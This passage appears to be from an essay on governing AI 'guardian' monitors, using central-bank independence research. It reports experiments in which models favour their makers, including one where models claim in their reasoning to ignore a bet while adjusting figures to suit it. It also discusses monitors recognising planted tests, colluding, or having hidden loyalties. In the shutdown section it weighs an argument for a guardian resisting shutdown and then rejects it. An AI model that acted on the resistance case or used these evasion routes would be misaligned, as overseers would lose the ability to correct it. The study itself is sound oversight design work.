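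Thomas Drechsel studied pressure on a single central bank, using archives to count contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Because most such contacts are harmless, he isolated the effect of pressure by using a known case, Richard Nixon's effort to get Chair Arthur Burns to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. He found that pressure raised prices for years without raising output.

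Cukierman and colleagues' legal independence score for the Federal Reserve was the same in the 1970s as in the 1950s, so it would have given no warning of this. A guardian's governing body should therefore log every contact that its members and technicians have with sponsors and with the people it oversees. A sudden run of phone calls before a difficult decision could reveal pressure even if the charter hasn't changed.

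### Regulators and judges

For regulators, the law appears to matter more. In *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), Hanretty and Koop used data on the appointment of chief executives to estimate how independent Western European agencies were in practice. They found that formal independence had an important effect, as did the rule of law and the number of veto players (institutions or parties that can block a change in policy). In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (2018), they found that formally independent regulators also make better decisions, as do those with more staff and wider powers.

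This is hard to reconcile with the finding that government allies more often get the best-protected posts. One possible reason is that researchers measure independence differently. A loyalist who serves out a long protected term looks captured to a researcher who counts party ties, but independent to one who counts early departures.

The evidence on judges is the most discouraging. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* reviews this research and cites some studies in which judges with stronger formal protection are slightly more independent in practice, and others in which they are slightly less independent. Economic growth is correlated with judges' independence in practice but not with their formal independence.

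Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, looked at combinations of protections and found that only the rules for selecting and removing judges made them more independent in practice, and that these rules worked in combination. The effect was strongest in authoritarian countries and where other institutions could check the executive. Democracies may have less to gain because their judges are already fairly independent.

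### Why one protection does so little

Laws leave gaps, and whoever has more power tends to fill them. A statute may specify who wins a dispute over interest rates but not how officials should respond when a minister calls. Governments also break clear rules when nobody can stop them, so independence depends heavily on courts, legislatures and opposition parties. *The independence of regulatory authorities* treats actual independence as a matter of degree, and statutes as an influence on it rather than a guarantee.

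A captor also needs only one way in. Suppose an overseer has five weak points, and a captor has a 50% chance of getting through each unprotected one and a 5% chance of getting through each protected one. With no protection, the captor succeeds 97% of the time. Protecting one point lowers that to 94%. Protecting four lowers it to 59%, and protecting the fifth lowers it to 23%. The last protection reduces the captor's chance of success by about thirteen times as much as the first, though all five are equally strong.

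A researcher who tested each protection separately in countries that had only one or two of them would probably conclude that none worked. The need to combine protections may also explain why secure tenure achieves less than expected when the government still controls appointments.

### A scoring sheet for guardians

The sheet below applies the central bank method to a single guardian. It is only an illustration, since no guardian exists to test it on.

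| | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | An overseen party chooses the governing body | An overseen party shares the choice | No overseen party takes part |
| Tenure | Someone can dismiss the body or retire the model at will | They must give notice but need no cause | They need a stated cause and a hearing before outsiders |
| Funding and computing | An overseen party can cut either within a year | It would need one to three years | It would need longer, or has no way to do so |
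| Control of training | One party can change the model alone | Outsiders can inspect a change first but can't stop it | Outsiders must test and approve every change |
| Access | An overseen party decides what the guardian sees | It can refuse requests, but the guardian publishes the refusals | It can't refuse |

Two hypothetical guardians watch the same AI company. The company founded guardian A on generous terms. Citizens chosen by lottery pick its governing body, and nobody can dismiss the body's members or retire the model without cause and an outside hearing. Its money is in a trust that the company can't access. But the model runs in the company's data centers, under a contract that either side can end with two years' notice, and the company's engineers update the model without asking anyone.

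Guardian B has several sponsors and a less impressive charter. The company appoints a third of the guardian's governing body, and parliament can dismiss any member with 30 days' notice. An industry-wide levy fixed for four years funds the guardian, and two unrelated cloud companies host it. A different laboratory develops it and must show each update to outside auditors, but doesn't need their approval. The company can refuse either guardian's requests for records, though both guardians publish the refusals.

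| | Guardian A | Guardian B |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tenure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Funding and computing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Control of training | 0 | 0.5 |
| Access | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.5 |

The averages are equal, but the company could neutralize guardian A with one update, even if guardian A's lottery and trust still worked perfectly. To control guardian B, the company would have to win over several people who don't work for it. The lowest score is therefore more useful than the average, and it also shows what to fix first. If outsiders had to test and approve every update, guardian A's lowest score would rise to 0.5 and its average to 0.8, well above guardian B's average.

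Someone who wanted guardian A to look better could also choose weights that favor it. If appointment and tenure count for 35% each and the rest for 10% each, A beats B by 0.80 to 0.55. If control of training counts for half and the others share the rest equally, B wins by 0.56 to 0.38. Whoever publishes such scores should publish all five numbers, and the guardian's sponsors shouldn't choose the weights.

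### Findings against a sponsor

A high score on the sheet would show only that a guardian is well protected on paper. Cukierman and colleagues also surveyed specialists about practice, asking among other things who had won when the bank and the government disagreed. A bank got full marks on that question only if it had clearly won some of these conflicts.

The equivalent for a guardian would be a finding against its own sponsor that the sponsor had to accept. Minor findings are weak evidence of independence, because whoever had captured the guardian might tolerate dozens of complaints about late paperwork in return for silence about one large transfer of power. A lack of findings could mean that the guardian has been captured, but it could also mean that the sponsor has behaved well.

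Comparing guardians helps with the second problem. Suppose all five review the same thousand actions and object about equally often overall. Guardian 3's sponsor took 100 of those actions. The other four guardians each object to about 30 of them, but guardian 3 objects to only 12. The sponsor's good behavior can't explain that gap, because all five reviewed the same actions.

### Do today's models favor their makers?

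Some AI models favor the company that made them, according to two sets of experiments from 2026. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked questions such as whether the story was accurate or whether it was a reason to boycott the company. Other models scored how favorable each answer was. The analysis adjusted for the fact that some models give more favorable answers about every company and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance.

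The measure of favoritism would be 1 if a model were as favorable as possible about its own maker and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else.

| Maker | Favoritism toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The last three are too close to zero to count as favoritism. xAI's figure amounts to about 0.6 points on the judging models' five-point scale, and OpenAI's to less than 0.15. A reader would not notice a bias that small in a single answer, but a guardian would apply it to every case.

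The experiment can't show where the favoritism came from. A company might train it in deliberately, or produce it by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might learn by itself to protect its maker.

A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models doubted whether a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. A guardian that demands more proof when its own sponsor is accused is biased, even if each of its doubts sounds reasonable.

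In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question with different company names. In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

In another test, a user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research on whether interesting work matters. When the dull job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a well-known paper on how employees can reshape a dull job, compared with only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A guardian could show the same bias in its choice of evidence even if everything it wrote was true.

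Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. The two sets of experiments covered only one of the sponsors a guardian might have, the developer. A guardian would need similar tests for its funder, its host and whoever appoints its governing body.

### Hiding the name and swapping it

In the test closest to a guardian's work, Betley and colleagues had coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI grade sets of four answers. The same model wrote all four, but they were randomly labeled as the work of different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labeled as Claude Opus 3's 37% of the time and the one labeled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent preferred answers labeled as GPT-4o's on everyday questions but not on proofs. Neither agent mentioned the labels when it presented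 its results.

A vague request to load only what a fair assessment needed fixed the problem in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers fixed it in both. Wherever possible, names should therefore be removed from a case before a guardian reads it. In Finke and Casper's experiment, the judging models showed no favoritism toward their own makers, even though the company in each story was identified to them. They had a detailed rubric for every question, which may have left less room for favoritism.

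Hiding names won't always work, since a guardian can't judge an order to the army without knowing who gave it. The governing body can test for bias in such cases by replacing the sponsor's name in real cases with that of a comparable body and checking whether the verdicts change. The swap must not change how dangerous the case is, as replacing an army with a museum would in a case about moving tanks.

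Testing whether a guardian favors its sponsor requires many cases. Suppose a guardian objects to 40% of actions presented under another party's name and 30% of those presented under its sponsor's. With 50 cases of each kind, chance could easily produce that gap. About 350 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Asking the guardian whether it is biased would be much easier but nearly useless. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their figures until the estimate triggered the donation, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet.

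A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual. Finke and Casper suggest this as one possible reason why, at each of the four companies whose models showed favoritism, the newest model showed the least. The experiments with hidden loyalties showed that swapping names doesn't reveal a loyalty unless testers try the right name.

### Before and after an update

A finding that a model shows little favoritism applies only to the version tested. Finke and Casper measured favoritism of 0.065 in DeepSeek's R1, 0.133 in the later V3.2 and 0.048 in the still later V4 Pro. These are separate models, not updates to one guardian, but they show that favoritism can double between releases and then fall by more than half.

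The governing body should therefore repeat the name swaps for every update and check how the gap between the sponsor's objection rate and other parties' changes. For example, the old version of a guardian might object to 40% of actions under other parties' names and 38% under its sponsor's, and the new version to 35% and 20%. The sponsor's rate has fallen by 18 points, of which 5 reflect general leniency, because the rate for other parties fell by the same amount, and the other 13 benefit only the sponsor.

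The timing of a guardian's updates can also suggest a lack of independence. An update soon after a finding against a sponsor resembles the dismissal of a disobedient central bank governor. The total number of updates is a poor measure, because developers replace models all the time. Suppose the weeks following such findings make up a fifth of the year, and 6 of a guardian's 10 updates fall within them. If the timing were random, the chance of 6 or more would be below 1%. The explanation may still be innocent, since a disputed finding can expose a real fault. The developer should have to show what the fault was, and the governing body should check whether the new version would still have made the finding.

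## Who holds the guardians and their governing bodies to account

A guardian with the top score on every line of the scoring sheet would be safe from interference by everyone it watches, and perhaps by everyone else. Three such guardians acting together could stop an elected government from doing almost anything, and the government couldn't dismiss their governing bodies, cut their funds or retrain them. The protections against capture would therefore also prevent voters from holding the guardians to account. Another body could oversee the guardians, but someone could capture that body too, so it would need its own overseer, and so on.

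A character in Plato's *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. About five centuries later, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom husbands set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that Juvenal was too gloomy, because the chain of guards doesn't have to be infinite.

### Guards in a circle

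In Hurwicz's simplest example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched by another.

The circle makes it harder to corrupt the guards one at a time. If nobody watched guard 3, a thief could bribe guard 3 first, then guard 2, then guard 1, and no honest guard would see a corrupt one. In a circle, an honest guard is always watching a corrupt one until all three have given in, so the thief has to win them all over at once.

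The argument holds only if watching a guard makes that guard behave truthfully, as Hurwicz acknowledges. A guard who sees a bribe must recognize it, want to report it, and have someone to tell who will act. Otherwise, three corrupt guards who cover for one another are as stable an arrangement as three honest ones.

Five guardians and their governing bodies could watch one another in the same way. Corrupting a whole circle of people at once is difficult, but a single update could alter every guardian built on the same model in one day. So the circle works only if the guardians come from several developers, and any that share a developer don't take the same update at the same time.

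Hurwicz also put some trust in people he called "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. A developer could try to train a guardian to be an intervenor. But auditors can't yet reliably tell an incorruptible model from one with a well-hidden loyalty, so a charter shouldn't depend on that training having worked.

His last reply is that if corrupt officials have corrupt supervisors who hold elected office, voters can vote those supervisors out. The chain of supervision can end with the voters because they are also the people the officials are supposed to protect. This works only if voters find out about the corruption, which is a problem for guardians that handle military and commercial secrets.

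### Planting violations

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, working paper 2010, journal article 2012) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Ann can't see whether he checks. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will always report one, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to check.

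In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of bombs onto inspectors' screens.

The same logic determines how much to pay the monitor. Suppose a check takes effort worth 1 unit of payment, and a share *p* of cases contain a planted violation. The monitor must earn at least 1/*p* for catching a planted violation and 1/(1 − *p*) for correctly passing a clean case. If 2% of cases are planted, those payments are 50 and about 1.02. Planting fewer violations takes fewer resources but requires a larger reward for each catch. At these minimum payments, always answering "clean" earns 1 on average with no effort, and honest checking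 also nets 1, after subtracting the effort from average payments of 2. Raising both payments makes honest checking the better choice.

A developer can reward a guardian model in training for correctly catching violations, and a governing body can refuse to recertify a guardian that misses too many. Payments may be more useful for the people and companies that run the model, since the model itself doesn't work for wages. For example, a cloud company saves money if it secretly runs a smaller version of the guardian, so part of its fee could depend on how many planted violations the guardian catches.

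Rahman's contract assumes that the monitor can't tell which violations are planted, and he concedes that collusion could defeat it. If Ann's cook saw her take the money and told Bob, Bob could collect his wage without counting. With an AI guardian, a sponsor who helps to write the tests might reveal them, or the model might recognize them itself. An honest guardian that catches 90% of violations would catch about 45 of 50 planted ones, while a corrupted guardian that recognized 80% of the planted ones and ignored every real violation would catch about 40. People could easily blame the difference on a hard batch of tests.

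The other four governing bodies should therefore write the tests separately, so that no single leak reveals them all. They could make each test by changing one fact in a real record, such as who signed an order. Each body would also give a court a sealed list of its tests in advance, so that an official caught in a real plot could not claim it was a drill.

Ann's rule has another flaw when applied to a guardian. If a waiter stole on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob would lose his wage by reporting the theft. In the model this doesn't matter much, because the staff have no reason to steal once monitoring works. But a guardian trained on such a rule could learn to raise alarms only about cases that look like tests. If it raises an alarm about a case that nobody planted, people need to investigate before counting the alarm as a mistake.

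### Is "preserve human control" a clear enough mandate?

Even an honest guardian may lack the right to overrule elected politicians. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters can't remove. He argues that expertise alone doesn't justify this, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. In his view, insulating officials from politics is justified when the public has broadly settled on a goal but politicians would be tempted to abandon it, provided the job doesn't involve big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

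Tucker adds rules for how to delegate. After a public debate, the legislature should set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. The agency's members should decide by equal votes and publish the principles they follow. A clear objective also limits what politicians can achieve by appointing friends, which matters because secure posts attract loyalists.

Tucker (2020) argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that a promise to pursue something indeterminate is hardly a promise. He contrasts a set rate of inflation with a general duty to pursue stable prices and full employment over the medium to long term. Canada's inflation target is 2%, within a band from 1% to 3%, and anyone can compare it with published figures. The goal "preserve human control" is much closer to the general duty. The last column of the table shows how a short list of forbidden actions would compare.

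| Tucker's test | Inflation target | "Preserve human control" | Short list of forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the public settled on the goal? | Broadly | On the goal, but not on when control is lost | Probably, for most items |
| Would politicians be tempted to abandon it? | Yes, before elections | Yes, if they might lose power | Yes |
| Does it avoid big choices about values? | Mostly | No | Mostly, if the legislature writes the list |
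| Can outsiders monitor it? | Yes | Hardly | Yes for blocks, less for missed violations |

The list might cover postponing an election past its legal date, giving command of AI-run weapons to anyone outside the lawful chain of command, and letting one person act alone to alter a guardian. But someone trying to take control can plan around the list. Tucker describes the same problem in banking, where firms obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

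A sensible division would let guardians block only what is on the list but warn about anything that seems to threaten human control. A warning leaves the decision with elected politicians, so the mandate to warn can be vaguer. When guardians notice a new kind of danger, they can ask the legislature to add it to the list.

A guardian's success is harder to measure than a central bank's. If nobody attempts a coup for ten years, the guardians may have deterred one, or there may never have been a plot. Planting violations can at least show whether the guardians would notice a real one.

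### Letting the public object

Tucker wants the main public debate to take place before the legislature sets the objective. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, want room for challenges afterwards as well. They write about AI companies, but their reasoning also applies to guardians. People disagree about what the public interest requires, the answer changes as new uses of AI appear, and an orderly consensus can hide that somebody was left out.

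Cohen and Suzor are skeptical of consultations that companies run themselves. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. But the company running such an exercise chooses the participants and the questions, and decides what to do with the answers. They say people need the ability to organize, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources to mount a real challenge.

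Civil society groups could have the right to challenge a guardian by asking why it had not objected to something, and it would have to answer within a fixed time. Complaints that repeat one another could share a single answer. The argument for insulating guardians from the public is that public pressure can be used to capture them. A popular leader could turn supporters against a guardian just before it had to rule on his conduct, or a captor could use AI to send it a hundred thousand complaints. These are reasons not to let public anger decide a case, but they don't rule out a right to challenge a decision.

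Published reasons make such challenges possible, and a model's reasons are unusually easy to test. Suppose a guardian blocks an order and explains that a required signature was missing. A court could run the preserved copy again on the same order with the signature added. If the guardian still objects, the missing signature was not the real reason, or not the only one. A court can't test a minister's reasons this way because the minister would remember the first decision.

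Tucker would have courts ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable and, if basic rights were at stake, whether it was also proportionate. A decision to block a purchase of computers would face only the first test, while a decision to block a political party's use of AI in its campaign would face both.

A guardian's charter should have no end date, but expiry dates are useful for its decisions and its mandate. A guardian's block could lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it. Canada's government and central bank renew their inflation target every five years, while the bank itself continues to operate. A legislature could review the list of forbidden actions every five years, with the old list staying in force until legislators agreed on a new one.

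A panel of citizens chosen by lot could prepare that review. It would read a sample of cases where the guardians blocked something, gave a warning or stayed silent, and recommend changes to the list. To avoid the problem with company consultations, the panel should pick its own cases and hire its own advisers. It shouldn't have the power to lift a block, because anyone trying to capture the guardians could then pressure its untrained members.

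### How Canada can overrule its central bank

According to *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of Tucker's book, his scheme would require politicians who think an independent agency is failing to object publicly and explicitly. Canada has a legal procedure for doing so, which resulted from a dispute between the government and the governor of its central bank.

By 1961 James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, had been criticizing Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government in speeches, and the government had been calling his monetary policy too restrictive. The government had no legal way to give him orders. In May it introduced a short bill declaring his post vacant, according to *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025). The House of Commons, where Diefenbaker had a large majority, passed the bill, but the Senate, controlled by the opposition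 Liberals, rejected it.

In a statement that July, Coyne (1961) argued that officers with secure tenure have a duty to Parliament to watch over the executive. He compared his post to those of the auditor general and the chief electoral officer. *A History of the Canadian Dollar* recounts that Coyne took the Senate's decision as a vindication and resigned. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2010) found the case against him "not proven", although monetary policy had been much too tight for a short time.

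Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the job on condition that the law make clear who had the last word. The result was a 1967 amendment, now section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). The finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister can, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive, and the bank must obey. The directive has to be specific and apply for a stated period. The government must publish it at once and put it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament next sits.

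Kronick and colleagues add that people expect the governor to resign immediately if the government issues a directive. The government can therefore win any dispute, but only by taking public responsibility for the policy and probably losing the governor. No Canadian government is known to have issued a directive.

Kronick and colleagues still worry that a government could abuse the power, and they consider four options. Parliament could leave the law alone. It could abolish the directive and rely on the government's power to remove a governor for bad behavior, but that could mean a long legal fight. It could allow directives only after the bank had missed its target for some time. They prefer the fourth option, which would require the minister to put the directive to Parliament as a motion before issuing it.

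### An override for guardians

Guardians will make mistakes, so there needs to be a way to override them. In the earlier example, where three of five guardians must agree to block an action, they wrongly block about 0.12% of harmless actions. If they review 10,000 actions a year, they would wrongly block about a dozen. Some of these mistakes could be serious, such as delaying troops sent to help after a flood. Requiring overrides to be in writing would make clear who was responsible, which partly answers Chief Justice Roberts's complaint that voters can't hold independent officials to account.

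The Canadian rule needs changes before it would suit a guardian. Parliament can reverse a bad interest rate a few weeks later, but it may not be able to reverse a seizure of power, so publishing the override afterwards is not enough. The fourth option is a better model, with a vote in the legislature before the override takes effect. The override should lift one block for a limited time and never allow anyone to change the guardian or its list. The official whose action the guardians blocked shouldn't be able to issue the override.

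In urgent cases, the head of government could lift a block on a reversible action immediately, subject to a vote within three days. For an irreversible action, the largest opposition party or a judge would also have to consent. Getting that consent could delay a lawful military response by hours, so the list of forbidden actions should exclude ordinary defense against an attack.

The override doesn't protect against a legislature whose majority supports the captor. Requiring two-thirds of the votes would help, but it would also let a minority keep a mistaken block in place. No voting rule can let an honest majority override a block while stopping a dishonest majority of the same size. The dishonest majority would still have to vote in public, and if members of the governing body resigned in protest, as Canadians expect a governor to do, the public would have a second warning.

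### Accepting shutdown from a suspect

Retirement is a harder case than an override. Under the procedure described earlier, a guardian's own governing body proposes retiring the guardian, and three of the other four bodies have to agree. Even if the guardian had good evidence that some members of these bodies were plotting to take power, it would still have to let them switch it off.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above completing a task. Models must always accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

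There is a serious argument for letting a guardian resist some shutdown orders. If it obeys them all, anyone who can give the order can disable it without having to bribe or retrain it. If ten of 1,000 shutdown orders came from people planning to seize power, a guardian that recognized nine of the ten and wrongly suspected 5% of the honest orders would resist about 59 orders, about 50 of them honest. Someone who thought a successful coup a hundred times worse than a wrongly delayed shutdown might accept those 50 mistakes to stop nine coups.

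That calculation assumes that the guardian is honest but uncertain. A guardian with a fault or a secret loyalty would also resist shutdown, especially when people were trying to repair it. Once a model can defeat a shutdown order, people can no longer correct it and must trust it to decide when to give up that ability. A small chance of that outcome outweighs the benefit in the example, particularly because people can resist a coup in the guardian's place.

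The guardian should therefore object openly and then comply. Before shutting down, it would send its evidence to the other four governing bodies and a court, and either the bodies or the court could suspend the retirement. Every guardian would also send the other bodies an hourly signal. If a signal stopped without a registered order, the bodies would investigate and could start a stand-in from the preserved weights. People would decide whether to start the stand-in, because the rule forbids a guardian from copying itself to avoid shutdown.

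In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much power people should give AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

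By Amodei's distinction, a guardian performs a task for people if they can lift its blocks and switch it off, even if the task is to stop other people. Otherwise, it has a share in governing them.

### When people can't follow the reasoning

All these checks depend on people being able to tell good work from bad. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always taken this ability for granted, because rulers and ruled had roughly similar minds. In his example, central banks publish minutes, testify to legislatures and can lose their leaders through the appointments process. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the governor, so one weak check doesn't ruin the others.

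Rost expects these checks to fail together once an AI far exceeds its overseers, because each depends on somebody being able to judge what the AI did. People can't use open records they don't understand, or punish bad decisions they don't recognize. For example, three independent checks that each catch 80% of bad decisions would together catch about 99%. If people could understand only half of the decisions, the three checks would catch about 50%, and a fourth would add less than half a percentage point. Relying on the same human understanding makes the checks less independent, as sharing a sponsor would.

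He applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent authority and finds that it fails four of them because it is so much more capable than citizens are. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, its tendency to expand its powers and the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks the other two need new political theory to explain how to justify a decision whose reasons citizens can't follow and how citizens can control such an authority.

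Rost acknowledges that such a system might seem certain to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so failure isn't automatic. More importantly, his analysis is limited to a single AI with binding authority, and he says that several AI systems checking one another could change it. Several guardians could find faults in one another's reasoning, but people would then have to judge which was right.

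The AI systems that a company or an army uses may become too capable for the guardian to follow, and the guardian may become too capable for its governing body to oversee. A stronger guardian would close the first gap but widen the second. Planted violations help less as these gaps grow, because people can plant only violations they can think of. The circle of guards also stops working if a guard can't recognize a violation when it sees one.

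Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. A further safeguard would be to let a guardian block an action only on evidence that a person can check, such as a forged signature, a missing record or an order sent outside the chain of command. Checking such evidence often doesn't take great ability, even when finding it does. If a plot were too intricate for any person to verify, the guardian could only warn about it, and people would have to decide whether to believe the warning.
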